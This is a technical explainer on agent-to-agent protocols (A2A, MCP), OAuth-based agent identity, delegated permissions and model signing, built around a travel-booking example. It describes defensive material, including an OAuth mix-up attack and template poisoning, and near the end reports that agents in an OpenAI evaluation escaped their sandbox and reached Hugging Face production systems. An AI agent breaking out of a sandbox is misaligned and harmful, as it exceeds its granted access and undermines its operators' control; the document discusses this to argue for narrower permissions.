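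The client can follow a task by checking its state periodically, keeping a connection open for live updates, or giving the remote agent a web address to notify. Notifications work best for long tasks, such as one that takes two days. However, someone could register an address inside another company's private network and make the remote agent send requests there. Ghumare reports that the specification advises agents to refuse private addresses for this reason. The client must check that each notification is for a task it started, and should expect some notifications to arrive twice.

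When the airline's agent pauses the task to ask about the early departure, the travel agent replies with a new message that carries the same task ID. As with MCP's questions to the user, the airline can't tell whether an employee or only the model answered.

A2A leaves more undefined when a task pauses for authorisation. An early A2A specification described this pause as a way to obtain extra credentials for another system, such as a frequent-flyer account for a group booking. AGNTCY's *Agent Identity and Task-Based Access Control* (2026) explains that the request can pass back along a chain of agents until it reaches someone who can decide. But version 1.0 of A2A deliberately does not define what the resulting permission covers, how long it lasts or how to revoke it. If the company approves a €600 deposit, no A2A rule stops the airline's agent from treating that as approval for the full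 fare. AGNTCY develops software to fill this gap, so it has an interest in pointing it out.

#### The result

The airline's agent returns its result as one or more artifacts, such as a PDF quote and the same details as structured data. The specification separates artifacts from messages because a client that disconnects and reconnects may miss some messages. If the airline's agent mentions a payment deadline only in a progress message, the customer may not learn of it. The travel company can reduce this risk by asking for the deadline in the structured data, where ordinary code can also check the price.

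If one employee later drops out, the travel agent has to start a new task, because the old one is finished. It can attach the same context ID, which groups related tasks, and list the old task as a reference.

### Versions and bindings

A2A changed quickly in its first year. The dates below come from Ghumare and Rijo.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 April 2025 | Google announces A2A |
| 19 May 2025 | First tagged release, 0.1.0 |
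| 23 June 2025 | Google hands the project to the Linux Foundation |
| 30 July 2025 | Version 0.3 moves the card from `agent.json` to `agent-card.json` |
| August 2025 | IBM's Agent Communication Protocol merges into A2A |
| 12 March 2026 | Version 1.0 |
| 17 August 2026 | A2A moves to the AAIF |
| November 2026 | 1.0.1 is the stable version; 1.1 is a release candidate, a near-final text for testing |

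*A New Chapter for A2A* (A2A Protocol, 2026) announced that the AAIF had accepted A2A as a "Growth Stage" project, and presented the move as protection against control by a single vendor. The practical change is modest because the Linux Foundation, which directs the AAIF, had already hosted A2A for more than a year.

Agent2Agent messages use only the first two parts of a version number, so an agent's card doesn't show whether the agent follows version 1.0 or 1.0.1. The distinction isn't needed, because the specification rules out compatibility differences between the two. Version 1.1 should also be safe for existing software. When the maintainers rename a field, they should keep the old name working until the next major version.

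The specification defines A2A's messages once and then maps them onto three kinds of connection, known as bindings.

| Binding | Sending a message | Checking a task | Character |
|---|---|---|---|
| JSON-RPC | `SendMessage` | `GetTask` | The general call format that MCP also uses |
| gRPC | `SendMessage` | `GetTask` | A compact binary format, common between services in data centres |
| HTTP with JSON | `POST /message:send` | `GET /tasks/{id}` | Ordinary web requests, the easiest to test by hand |

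All three bindings are supposed to work identically, but in some products they don't. According to documentation from Corti, a healthcare AI company, its HTTP binding reports both `AUTH_REQUIRED` and `REJECTED` as `FAILED`, with a note on the cause. A client that read only the state would therefore treat a task that needed a login as one that had failed. Buyers should test how tasks pause on the binding they plan to use.

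#### What broke between 0.3 and 1.0

Version 1.0 of A2A broke compatibility with older clients, which the maintainers called unavoidable in the summary of their talk at AGNTCon+MCPCon Europe (2026). The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A v1.0*, the second part of Ghumare's guide, compares the old and new forms.

| | Version 0.3 | Version 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Address in the card | One `url` | An ordered list, `supportedInterfaces` |
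| Operation for sending | `message/send` | `SendMessage` |
| Task state | `working` | `TASK_STATE_WORKING` |
| Type of a message part | A separate label, `kind` | The field's own name, such as `text` |
| Flag for the longer card | `supportsAuthenticatedExtendedCard` | `capabilities.extendedAgentCard` |

According to *What's New in A2A Protocol v1.0*, the new spelling of the states follows ProtoJSON, a standard way to write Google's Protocol Buffers data as JSON. Both AGNTCY and the guide list the authorisation pause as an addition in 1.0, although *Life of a Task* already included it under the old spelling.

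Some errors appear only when the software runs. Under version 0.3, the server software tolerated an agent sending a quick message and then task updates in the same stream. Under version 1.0, it rejects anything other than a single message or a task followed by updates. Ghumare calls this the most common problem when developers move a working agent to the new version.

Agents treat a request without an `A2A-Version` header as version 0.3, so a developer who forgets the header will get the old behaviour, or an error if the agent supports only 1.0. An airline can serve clients on both versions by listing an address for each, as in the sample card.

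Code libraries began supporting A2A 1.0 at different times. Microsoft's *A2A v1 Is Here* (2026) announced support in the company's .NET packages in April, while the A2A project's own JavaScript library was not ready until 22 July, four months after the specification. The travel company should check the library for its programming language before promising a date for 1.1.

### Alternatives to A2A

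Several other projects address the same problem, or a part of it that A2A leaves out. They differ greatly in how ready they are.

| Project | Status | Use for the travel company |
|---|---|---|
| Agent Communication Protocol | Merged into A2A | None; use A2A |
| Agent Network Protocol | Draft specification with open-source code | Trials |
| AGNTCY and SLIM | Live open-source software | Can run alongside A2A |
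| Agora | Research paper with sample code | Experiments |
| ERC-8004 | Draft Ethereum standard with live registries | Only with partners that accept a public blockchain |
| Agent Client Protocol | Live | Connecting its programmers' editors to coding agents |
| Lab Agent Protocol | Paper; a design without an implementation | None |

#### The two protocols called ACP

IBM's BeeAI project introduced the Agent Communication Protocol in March 2025. Developers could call an agent with ordinary web tools and no special library, and A2A's HTTP binding offers much the same convenience. They could also put an agent's description inside its software package so that others could find the agent offline. IBM's overview still lists the protocol next to A2A without mentioning that the two have merged, so a buyer could easily mistake it for a live competitor.

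"ACP" also stands for the Agent Client Protocol, which the maker of the Zed code editor released in 2025. It connects a code editor to a coding agent, so programmers can follow and approve the agent's changes in the editor they already use. It does not help agents from different companies find each other. OpenAI and Stripe have since used the same initials for their Agentic Commerce Protocol, which handles purchases. A contract that calls for "ACP support" is therefore ambiguous unless it gives the protocol's full name.

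#### Identity and negotiation without a central authority

A2A clients normally locate an agent through its web domain. The Agent Network Protocol (ANP) identifies agents by decentralised identifiers, a format from the World Wide Web Consortium. Each identifier leads to a file with the agent's public keys, and the agent proves its identity by signing with the matching private key. No central authority has to issue the identifier. But in the method ANP designed for agents, the file sits on a web server, so whoever controls the domain can replace the keys.

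ANP also has a layer in which two agents agree on how to communicate before they start work. Agora, which researchers at the University of Oxford proposed in 2024, centers on such negotiation. One agent offers a document that describes a message format in a mix of plain language and code, and the other accepts it or suggests a different one. Each document has an identifier computed from its text, so both agents can confirm that they have the same version. The travel agent and the airline's agent could agree on a format for group fares that no standards body has defined.

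This flexibility makes guardrails harder to write. The company's payment rule depends on the amount being in a particular field, and a format that two models have just agreed on may put it somewhere else. To implement a format, Agora's agents may also write and run code based on a document from an unknown party. The company would have to restrict its agent to formats that a person had approved, and would then lose much of the benefit of flexible formats.

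#### Group messaging

Cisco started AGNTCY, now a Linux Foundation project, which develops directories, identity software and messaging for agents. Its messaging layer is Secure Low-Latency Interactive Messaging (SLIM). A2A's standard bindings connect one client to one remote agent at a time, while SLIM sends messages through relays to groups of agents and encrypts the messages so that the relays can't read them. This could help if the airline, a hotel and a coach company all had to adjust to the same delay.

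SLIM complements A2A more than it competes with it. The A2A specification permits custom bindings, so A2A messages can travel over SLIM. Both sides would need extra software, which is hard to justify for a conversation between two agents.

#### Public registries on a blockchain

ERC-8004, a proposal from August 2025, defines three registries for Ethereum, a public blockchain. The first gives each agent an entry that points to its description and addresses, which can include an A2A card. The second stores feedback from clients, and the third stores the results of independent checks. Its developers put working registries on the main Ethereum network in January 2026.

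A public registry would let the travel agent look up an airline it has never dealt with, but would be much less useful for judging whether the airline is good. A dishonest operator can open many accounts and praise its own agent from each of them, and the blockchain will preserve the fake reviews. Companies may also not want a permanent public record of which suppliers they use.

#### A design for laboratory instruments

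Some proposals extend A2A for a particular industry. The Lab Agent Protocol (Zhu, Gao and colleagues, 2026, *LAP*) is designed for agents that operate scientific instruments. It keeps A2A's cards and tasks, and adds instrument reservations and a confirmation step for dangerous operations. An operator's approval of such an operation is valid only for that task with those exact settings. A similar rule would fix the deposit problem in the group booking, because approval of €600 would not be valid for any other amount. Zhu and colleagues have not tested the design in a working system.

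### Whether A2A duplicates MCP

Most companies could arguably do without A2A. The airline could put its entire agent behind one MCP tool called `request_group_fare`, with a single text field as input. The Tasks extension would handle the two-day wait, and Agentic AI Foundation's *Handle Long-Running MCP Tool Calls with the Tasks Extension* includes multi-step agent workflows among the slow jobs the extension is meant for. Most of A2A's basic operations have a counterpart in MCP.

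| Need | MCP with Tasks | A2A |
|---|---|---|
| Start slow work | A tool call, answered with a task reference | `SendMessage`, answered with a task |
| Check progress | `tasks/get` | `GetTask` |
| Stop the work | `tasks/cancel` | `CancelTask` |
| Ask a question midway | "input_required" | `INPUT_REQUIRED` |

A company that already runs MCP would avoid a second set of libraries, login settings and security reviews. The overlap may also grow, because MCP's maintainers plan to move Tasks back into the main specification.

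The usual reply, which Ghumare takes from the A2A specification, is that using a tool differs from delegating work to another agent. A2A standardises how agents describe their skills, turn down a job, pause for authorisation and connect a new task to an earlier one. An airline could build this into MCP tools, but it would have to invent the names and fields itself.

The reply is more convincing for a large market than for a single pair of companies. The fields an airline invents are a small nuisance if the travel company deals only with that airline. If it deals with forty, its developers would have to learn forty ways of reporting that a booking can't be taken, and a common set of task states would save them real work. It would do so only if the airlines adopted A2A and used the states in the same way, which Corti's documentation gives some reason to doubt.

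### Choosing between a tool call, A2A and a private format

A tool call is enough when the travel agent can fill in all the inputs beforehand and the other side doesn't need to use judgment. Searching for fares on a given date and paying a known amount both qualify, even if the search takes ten minutes. Tool calls are also easier to guard, because their inputs have fixed names and types. A company that could use either protocol should normally make payments through a tool call, even if the agents exchanged A2A messages beforehand.

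A2A makes sense when another organisation runs the agent, the request is open-ended, and the work may pause for questions or end in a refusal. The group fare example meets all three conditions. If only one applies, the company should first consider an MCP tool.

Inside one company, a private message format is often enough. Dougherty (2026), in *Talking to Agents with a2a (as a human!)*, says that even the most advanced multi-agent systems still run on a single machine. If the travel agent and an expenses agent are parts of the same program, and one team can change both together, a standard protocol adds work for little gain. Dougherty instead recommends A2A for connecting an agent to its user interface. Each agent framework has its own interface, and with A2A a developer can change frameworks without rewriting the user interface.

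Private message formats take more work once agents run as separate programs. Eon, a cloud data company, built an assistant from several specialist agents and then had to move three of them out of the main program. The Agentic AI Foundation's *What We Learned Putting A2A Into Production* reports that Eon chose A2A to avoid designing a separate message format for each one. A2A did not carry the identity of the person asking, or enough detail about an answer's origins for a colleague to check it. Three more problems appeared in production. Eon would still choose A2A, which is decent evidence that the protocol can be worthwhile within a company, though this is only one company's experience.

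The travel company can try all this with little work before it commits. A2A Protocol's *Meet the A2A CLI* (2026) introduces an official command-line program for version 1.0. The command `a2a card get` fetches an agent's card, and `a2a send` sends it a message. The program can also turn a simple script into a temporary A2A agent. A developer could write a script that always fails and see whether the travel agent reports the failure or wrongly tells twelve people that they have seats. The project intends these temporary agents for testing and demonstrations and warns against using them in production.

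## Establishing an agent's identity and limiting its authority

Before the airline sells the travel agent a ticket, it needs to know which agent is calling, who that agent is acting for, and what the agent is allowed to do. A login may establish only one of these. If the employee gives the agent her airline password, the airline sees only the employee. It can't tell a ticket she bought from one the agent bought after misreading an e-mail, and it can't let the agent search for fares without also letting it cancel her other trips.

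NIST's *Back to the Future*, a blog post by two of the agency's identity specialists, reports that people have quickly got into the habit of sharing credentials with agents. Many developers instead use an API key, a fixed secret string that a program sends with each request. Anyone who finds the key can use it, and it usually gives access to the whole service. NIST wants each agent to have its own identifier and credentials, tied to the user or system that operates it.

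### One access token, from consent to ticket

OAuth 2 lets a user give a program limited access to an account without revealing the password. The program receives an access token, a string that it sends with each request. OpenID Connect builds on OAuth and adds an identity token, a signed statement about who logged in.

Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) applies OAuth to MCP. The client requests access, the MCP server offers the tools, and an authorisation server logs the user in and issues tokens. If the employee connects the travel agent to the airline, the steps are:

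1. The client calls the airline's MCP server without a token. The server refuses, and its reply gives the location of its login details and the scope that the call needs. A scope is a named permission, such as `fares:read`.
2. The client downloads the details, finds out which authorisation server the airline uses, and records that server's name.
3. The client makes up a random secret. It sends the employee's browser to the authorisation server with a hash of the secret (a fingerprint that doesn't reveal it), the address of the MCP server and the scopes it wants.
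4. The employee logs in and approves the request on the authorisation server's own page, so the agent never sees her password.
5. The authorisation server sends the browser back to the client with a temporary code and, ideally, its own name.
6. The client checks the name and sends the code and the secret to the authorisation server, which hashes the secret and compares the result with the hash from step 3. A thief who intercepted only the code would fail here.
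7. The client receives an access token and attaches it to every request. The MCP server checks that the token is still valid and that the authorisation server issued it for this particular MCP server.

The agent can now search for fares. When it tries to buy one, the server rejects the request again and lists `fares:buy` as the missing scope. The client then requests a new token that covers both the old scopes and the new one. Permissions therefore tend to accumulate over a long job, so a cautious company would discard the token after each trip and start the next with a short list of scopes.

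Ordinary access tokens are bearer tokens, which work for whoever holds them. NIST recommends adding Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession (DPoP), which requires the client to prove that it also holds a matching private key. Scopes are crude too, because `fares:buy` doesn't limit the price. Rich Authorization Requests, another OAuth extension, can express a limit such as €500, but only if the airline's software supports it.

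MCP makes authorisation optional, so a supplier could truthfully advertise an MCP server that has no login. Remote servers that support authorisation should follow MCP's rules for it, while local servers should take their credentials from the machine they run on.

### What MCP's July 2026 rules changed

The July version made six changes to authorisation. Tabata (2026) points out in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28* that none of them introduced a new concept, since OAuth deployments had faced the same problems for years. MCP makes these problems more pressing because one client may deal with dozens of servers that use different authorisation servers.

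#### The mix-up attack

DeCock (2026), in *Hardening OAuth in the newest 2026-07-28 MCP Release Candidate*, describes an attack by a criminal who controls one of those authorisation servers. Suppose the employee connects the travel agent to a fake hotel site. The hotel's authorisation server redirects her browser to the airline's, where she sees the genuine login page and approves the request. The airline's server sends a code to the client, but the client treats the hotel's server as the one that issued the code, so it sends the code there. The criminal can now try to exchange the code for access to her airline account. The random secret from step 3 gives little protection, because the client sends that to the hotel as well.

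*OAuth 2.0 Authorization Server Issuer Identification* (RFC 9207), by Meyer zu Selhausen and Fett, provides the defence. The authorisation server adds a parameter called `iss`, for "issuer", containing its own name. The client expects the hotel's name but finds the airline's, so it stops before sending the code anywhere.

MCP clients must now make this check whenever the `iss` parameter is present, but the specification only recommends that authorisation servers send it. If the airline's server leaves it out, the fake hotel can avoid advertising support for it, and the client will proceed without the check. The travel company should therefore ask its suppliers whether their servers send `iss`. A future version of MCP will probably require `iss`.

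The client must also compare the names character by character, so an airline that writes its server's name with a final slash in one place and without one in another will lock out its customers.

#### Registering the client

An authorisation server needs to know something about a client before it shows the employee a consent page. A developer can register the client by hand, which is tedious with forty airlines. MCP used to rely on dynamic registration, in which the client sends its details to each server and receives an ID. The July version deprecated this in favour of client metadata documents. The client's ID is now a web address, where the travel company publishes a file like this:

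```
{
  "client_id": "https://travel.example.com/agent.json",
  "client_name": "Example travel agent",
  "redirect_uris": ["https://travel.example.com/callback"]
}
```

Under Model Context Protocol's *Client Registration* (2026), the authorisation server checks that the `client_id` exactly matches the file's address and that the code will go only to a listed redirect address. The airline can accept any client or only those from domains it trusts.

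The method is weaker for programs on the employee's computer, which usually receive the code at a `localhost` address. Another program on the machine can present the genuine client's ID and listen at the same address. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) says that metadata documents alone can't prevent this, and recommends that the authorisation server show an extra warning.

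Clients that still register by hand or dynamically must store each set of credentials under the name of the server that issued it. If the airline changes its login provider, the client must not try its old credentials on the new one. Clients that use metadata documents don't need separate credentials, because the same address works as an ID everywhere.

MCP's rules depend partly on unfinished specifications. OAuth 2.1 and the specification for client metadata documents are Internet-Drafts, although RFC 9207 is a Proposed Standard.

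#### Letting the employer decide

In MCP's ordinary authorization flow, each employee approves each server, so a company with 1,000 employees and ten MCP servers needs 10,000 approvals. Enterprise-Managed Authorization, an MCP extension that became stable on 18 June 2026, moves the decision to the company's identity provider, the service staff use to log in to their work accounts.

The employee logs in once. The client then asks the identity provider for an Identity Assertion JWT Authorization Grant (ID-JAG), a signed statement about the employee intended for one authorisation server. The Agentic AI Foundation describes this as asking the company whether the client may access a given server. If company policy allows it, the client exchanges the ID-JAG for an ordinary access token at the airline's authorisation server. The employee never sees the airline's consent page.

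Model Context Protocol's *Enterprise-Managed Authorization* (2026) named Okta as the first supported identity provider, Claude and Visual Studio Code as clients, and seven companies with compatible servers. Atlassian, one of the seven, described its support as a private beta, so not every customer of a listed company can necessarily use the feature. Anthropic also lets Claude issue the signed statement. An airline that accepts a statement issued this way is relying on Anthropic, rather than the employer, to vouch for the employee.

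According to the Model Context Protocol project, when a company withdraws an employee's access at the identity provider, the employee immediately loses access in every client. This probably applies only to new access tokens. A token that the airline has already issued will normally work until it expires, unless the airline checks whether access has been withdrawn.

### What an A2A Agent Card can ask for

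An A2A Agent Card can declare five kinds of login, according to docs.rs' *a2a-protocol-types 0.5.0*, which documents a code library for the protocol. Some help the airline answer its three questions much more than others.

| Scheme | Which agent is calling? | On whose behalf? | What may it do? |
|---|---|---|---|
| API key | Whoever has the key | Unknown, unless the airline issues a key per user | Usually anything the key opens |
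| HTTP authentication | Depends on the password or token | Depends on the password or token | Depends on the password or token |
| OAuth 2.0 | The registered client | Usually the user who consented | What the scopes allow |
| OpenID Connect | The registered client | The user who logged in | What the scopes allow |
| Mutual TLS | The holder of a certificate's private key | Unknown | Needs separate rules |

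Mutual TLS is the best way to identify the agent, because the private key never travels over the network. It could be combined with OAuth, which is better at identifying the user and limiting what the agent can do. API keys are the weakest choice. Google Cloud's *Package lf.a2a.v1* shows that an agent card may specify that the key be sent in a URL, where it can easily end up in server logs. MCP forbids clients to put access tokens in URLs.

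An agent's A2A card only lists the credentials the agent requires. An early A2A specification left the client to obtain them outside the protocol.

The airline can also list the scopes that each skill requires, so that quoting a group fare needs less authority than buying one. But an A2A message has no field for the skill it invokes, and AGNTCY notes that the receiving agent has to work this out from the text. Software at the airline's boundary can block an MCP call to `cancel_booking` by name, but it can't use the same check on a cancellation request written as ordinary text in an A2A message.

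### Passing on part of a permission

Suppose the employee lets the travel agent read her calendar and buy a fare of up to €500. The travel agent has already found free dates, so it gives a second agent permission only to buy the fare. The second agent then asks to read the calendar.

- The employee's grant: *G*₀ = {read calendar, buy fare up to €500}
- What the travel agent passes on: *G*₁ = {buy fare up to €500}
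- What the second agent requests: *R* = {read calendar}

The calendar service should refuse. *R* is a subset of *G*₀, so a service that looked only at what the employee had approved would let the request through. But *R* is not a subset of *G*₁, which is all the second agent holds. The authority it can use is whatever appears in both its request and its own grant:

*G*₁ ∩ *R* = ∅

The same rule applies however long the chain gets. Each agent may pass on all or part of what it holds but can't add anything:

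*G*ₙ ⊆ … ⊆ *G*₂ ⊆ *G*₁ ⊆ *G*₀

For this to work with money, "buy fare up to €500" has to mean the set of all purchases at or below that price. A €300 limit is then a subset, while a €600 limit isn't. However, the rule doesn't cap total spending. If the travel agent gives the same €500 permission to two agents, both delegations follow the rule, but the agents can spend €1,000 between them. Enforcing a total budget requires a shared counter or a permission that works only once.

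The travel agent could still decide to share the calendar, since it holds that permission itself. That would satisfy the rule if the employee had allowed the agent to pass the permission on, but someone should make the decision deliberately.

**Neither MCP nor A2A enforces the subset rule.** MCP comes closer because a server must reject tokens meant for another server and may not pass a client's token on to a third party. If the airline's server needs to call a payment company, it has to get a separate token. These rules restrict where a token can be used, but they don't require anyone to compare the new token's permissions with the employee's original grant. Checking a token's destination also doesn't identify its holder, so if the travel agent carelessly gave its calendar token to the second agent, the calendar service would accept it.

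A2A requires agents to check who may see or change a task, but lets each agent set the rules for those checks. The current draft of the specification adds that pausing a task for authorisation doesn't itself authorise anything, and that one approval doesn't automatically cover later messages in the same task. However, AGNTCY lists narrowing authority each time one agent passes work to another among the things that still need a standard.

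For now, the company has to enforce the rule in its own systems. Its authorisation server can issue the second agent a separate token with only the purchase scope, and the calendar service can refuse every agent except the travel agent. AGNTCY's software lets administrators list the tools that each agent may call and require a person's approval for some of them. It checks the list at each call, so a change can take effect before the old token expires. But each agent's list applies to all its tasks, so an agent allowed to buy fares for one task can also buy them during another.

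### Proposals that would fill the gap

| Proposal | What it would contribute | Status |
|---|---|---|
| SPIFFE and SPIRE | An identity for each running program | Deployed |
| Token exchange | Swapping a token for a narrower one | Deployed |
| ID-JAG | Access across company boundaries without a consent page | Deployed; specification still a draft |
| WIMSE | Program identities that work across several systems | Draft |
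| *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* | Advice on combining existing standards for agents | Draft |
| Transaction Tokens | A record of the original request along a chain of calls | Draft |
| Decentralised identifiers for agents | Identity without a central issuer | Available in some software |
| Verifiable credentials inside A2A tasks | Proof of an agent's qualifications | Idea |
| Task-scoped tokens for A2A | Permission tied to one task and one action | Idea |

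#### Identity for running programs

SPIFFE is a framework for giving cryptographic identities to running programs, called workloads, and SPIRE is software that implements it. Before issuing an identity, SPIRE checks evidence about the program, such as the machine it runs on and the account it runs under, so developers don't have to store a password in the agent's files. This suits agents that exist for only a few minutes. SPIRE establishes which program is calling, but the company still needs OAuth or something like it to record whom the program is working for.

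The IETF's working group on Workload Identity in Multi-System Environments (WIMSE) is extending the idea to programs that call one another across different systems. In 2026 it adopted *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), a draft by people who work for companies including AWS, OpenAI and Okta. The draft treats an agent as another kind of workload and describes how to apply existing standards instead of defining a new protocol.

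In March, the IETF draft on AI agent identity was only its writers' own proposal, although the security vendor SecureW2 covered it under the headline *The IETF Just Told AI Agents to Get Certificates*. By September, the working group had adopted it and replaced it with a draft under the group's name. That is progress, but it means only that the group has agreed to work on the text. The July version was heading for informational status, so even a finished document might not bind those who claim to follow it. Its advice is still useful. According to SecureW2, the draft calls fixed API keys an "antipattern" for agent identity and gives each agent exactly one identifier.

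#### Narrower tokens

Token exchange, defined in RFC 8693, lets a program trade one token for another with a different destination or fewer permissions. mcp.directory's *MCP Enterprise-Managed Authorization, Explained (2026)* (2026) explains that the MCP extension for employers already uses token exchange to obtain the ID-JAG. The travel company could use token exchange to trade a token that covers the calendar and the purchase for one that covers only the purchase. The authorisation server would have to apply the subset rule, because exchanging a token doesn't automatically reduce its permissions.

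Transaction Tokens carry details of the original request through a series of calls. NIST expects them to help ensure that authority shrinks as agents delegate it. However, the Internet-Draft that defines them covers only calls within a single trust domain, roughly one organisation's systems. It would help between the travel agent and the company's expenses agent, but not between the travel agent and the airline. Another Internet-Draft covers sharing authorisation information between domains.

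AGNTCY has sketched a token that would tie a permission to one A2A task. Adapted to the €500 fare, with a price limit added, it might contain:

```
{
  "sub": "employee@example.com",
  "exp": 1796482327,
  "cnf": {"jkt": "[fingerprint of the second agent's key]"},
  "act": {
    "sub": "second-agent",
    "act": {"sub": "travel-agent"}
  },
  "a2a": {"taskId": "task-204"},
  "authorization_details": [{
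    "type": "agentic_task",
    "actions": ["buy_fare"],
    "locations": ["https://mcp.example-air.com"],
    "max_amount_cents": 50000
  }]
}
```

With this token, the airline could answer all three of its questions. `act` names the second agent and the travel agent that delegated to it. `sub` names the employee. The last block limits the action, the server and the price. `cnf` ties the token to the second agent's key, so a thief couldn't use a copy, and `exp` sets when the token expires. AGNTCY's software doesn't issue such tokens yet, and no standard requires the airline to understand one.

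AGNTCY has also suggested an extension that would let a caller name the skill it wants to use. The receiving agent would have to treat this declaration as a limit on the caller's existing permissions. Otherwise, a caller could gain new permissions by declaring them.

AGNTCY supports its case with an OpenAI security evaluation. Agents assigned to solve a benchmark escaped their sandbox through a previously unknown flaw and reached production systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. AGNTCY blames the practice of giving authority to the agent instead of the task. This is only partly convincing, because an agent that exploits a software flaw bypasses the permission check, and narrower tokens wouldn't have closed the flaw. They could have reduced the damage from any credentials the agents found.

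#### Credentials from third parties

AGNTCY supports its own type of decentralised identifier, `did:agntcy`, as well as identities from ordinary providers such as Okta. It can also wrap an Agent Card in a "badge", a signed credential that the airline can check without having dealt with the agent before. The badge shows who published the card, but the airline must still decide whether to trust that publisher.

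DSR Corporation's *OID4VC in Agent2Agent protocol* (2026) proposes a related use, in which the airline's agent could ask the travel agent during a task for a credential from an independent body, perhaps a travel agency licence. This would help an airline deal with agents it doesn't know, but it would not limit what a licensed agent does next.

### NIST's concept paper and what followed

*Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, February 2026) asks for comments on a project to show how existing identity standards could work for agents. It comes from NIST's National Cybersecurity Center of Excellence (NCCoE), which builds example systems from commercial products and publishes guides to them. The paper lists questions and candidate standards, including MCP, OAuth, OpenID Connect and SPIFFE, but sets no requirements to comply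 with. One question is how to give an agent only the authority it needs when nobody can fully predict what it will have to do.

*Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (Galluzzo, 2026) reports that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. NIST has since published a summary of them and opened an online resource hub. NCCoE's project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* (it now uses the administration's abbreviation for "Super Intelligence"), still lists the project's status as soliciting comments. The practice guide, with tested example systems, is still only planned.

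In the follow-up post, NIST argues that new solutions should build on established identity practice. A commenter objected that permissions control what an agent can access but not what it does with that access. This is correct, and it is a reason to add guardrails on the agent's actions, but permissions are still necessary. NIST also warns against relying on users to control those actions, because users who are asked for approval too often learn to click "allow" without reading.

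The project will give the travel company only limited help at first. Booth and colleagues concentrate on agents inside an enterprise, where one organisation can control both the agent and the systems it uses, and leave external agents from untrusted sources for possible later work. The guide may therefore explain how the company can restrict its own travel agent's access to the calendar well before it explains how an airline can deal with an unfamiliar agent.

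## Verifying that models, messages and records have not been altered

An access token can show the airline that the travel agent may buy a ticket, but not that the agent still runs the model the company tested last month or that nobody edited the agent's log after a bad purchase. Companies can detect such changes with hashes and digital signatures, which work in much the same way for model files, messages, photographs and logs.

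### Signing a model and checking it before use

A hash function turns a file of any size into a short fingerprint called a hash. With SHA-256, a common choice, the hash has 64 hexadecimal digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and nobody knows a practical way to make a different file with that hash.

Suppose a model consists of three files: the weights (the numbers it learned in training), a configuration file that describes its structure, and a tokenizer that splits text into pieces. Real weights can fill hundreds of gigabytes, but each file in this example contains only a few letters so that readers can check the hashes themselves.

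| File | Contents | SHA-256 hash, first eight digits |
|---|---|---|
| `weights.safetensors` | hello | 2cf24dba |
| `config.json` | abc | ba7816bf |
| `tokenizer.json` | hello world | b94d27b9 |

1. The publisher hashes each file.
2. It writes the file names and full hashes into a list, called a manifest.
3. It signs the manifest with its private key and publishes the signature with the files.
4. The user checks the signature with the publisher's public key.
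5. The user hashes the files on her own disk and compares the results with the manifest. She loads the model only if every hash matches.

Changing "hello" to "Hello" in the weights file alters only one byte, but the hash then starts with 185f8db3 and step 5 fails. If the attacker also writes the new hash into the manifest, the old signature no longer matches and step 4 fails. Making a new valid signature requires the publisher's private key.

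Step 4 works only if the user has the right public key. A certificate helps with this. It is a statement, signed by a certificate authority, that a key belongs to a particular person, organisation or web domain.

A publisher that keeps one private signing key for years risks having it stolen. *Taming the Wild West of ML*, from the open-source signing service Sigstore, describes an alternative in which the training software proves its identity and receives a certificate that lasts just long enough to sign one model. Sigstore then records the signature and certificate in a transparency log, a public record whose operator can add entries but can't change old ones without detection. If a rogue employee signs a model in the company's name, the company can find the entry if someone is watching the log, but customers may have loaded the model by then.

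Several standards apply these ideas to different objects.

| Object | Standard | Kind of document |
|---|---|---|
| Model files | OpenSSF Model Signing | Foundation specification |
| Record of how a file was made | SLSA provenance | Foundation specification |
| List of components | CycloneDX and SPDX | Formal standards (ECMA-424 and ISO/IEC 5962:2021) |
| Messages in transit | TLS 1.3 | IETF standards track |
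| Agent Cards | Card signatures in A2A 1.0 | Optional part of a foundation specification |
| Images, video, audio and documents | C2PA Content Credentials 2.4 | Foundation specification |
| Public records of signed statements | SCITT architecture | IETF Proposed Standard (RFC 9943) |
| Running systems | Remote attestation | Informational IETF architecture (RFC 9334); evidence formats vary by chip maker |

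### Model files

OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS), from the Open Source Security Foundation, follows the procedure above closely. Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues (2025), in *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification*, describe a separate signature file that lists every part of the model with its hash and covers the whole list with one signature. Publishers can sign through Sigstore, with a company certificate or with a plain key. With Sigstore, the commands look like this:

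```
model_signing sign ./travel-model

model_signing verify ./travel-model \
  --signature model.sig \
  --identity "release@model-maker.example" \
  --identity_provider "https://login.model-maker.example"
```

The last two lines specify whose signature the user will accept. They are essential because anyone can sign a model through Sigstore under their own account.

The software is new. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced the first full version of the code library in April 2025, and the specification followed in June. Sigstore's *model-signing 1.1.1* (2025) was still the latest release in May 2026 and carried the label "Alpha". Some large publishers use it anyway. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from the industry group Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), reports that since March 2025 NVIDIA has signed every model it publishes in its NGC catalogue.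 HiddenLayer, a security company that helped write the specification, names Google's Kaggle as another adopter.

Fewer systems check the signatures. According to *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026), checking at download remains a manual step. Red Hat, however, ships a program that checks a model's signature before the model starts on Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software on many machines. NVIDIA's NIM software automatically compares downloaded files with stored checksums, but customers run the signature check themselves, according to the company's *Model Signature Verification*. The automatic check catches a damaged download, but an attacker who can replace both a file and its checksum will get past it.

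A publisher also has to sign a model's templates, the small files that format a user's message for the model. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes an attack that works when the signature covers the weights but not the templates. Signing the whole bundle, and checking the signature when the model runs, prevents the attack.

Integrity checks become burdensome for very large models. *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models* (2025) notes that some models exceed a terabyte and that every change to a model requires new hashes and a new signature. It proposes computing the hashes on graphics processors. CoSAI suggests splitting large files and hashing the pieces in parallel.

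#### Converted copies

To fit a model on a laptop, many people download a quantised copy, which stores the weights with fewer bits. Often someone other than the model's maker produced the copy, and the maker's signature on the original files doesn't cover it. Whoever made the copy could sign it, but that would only show who made it, not that the conversion was faithful.

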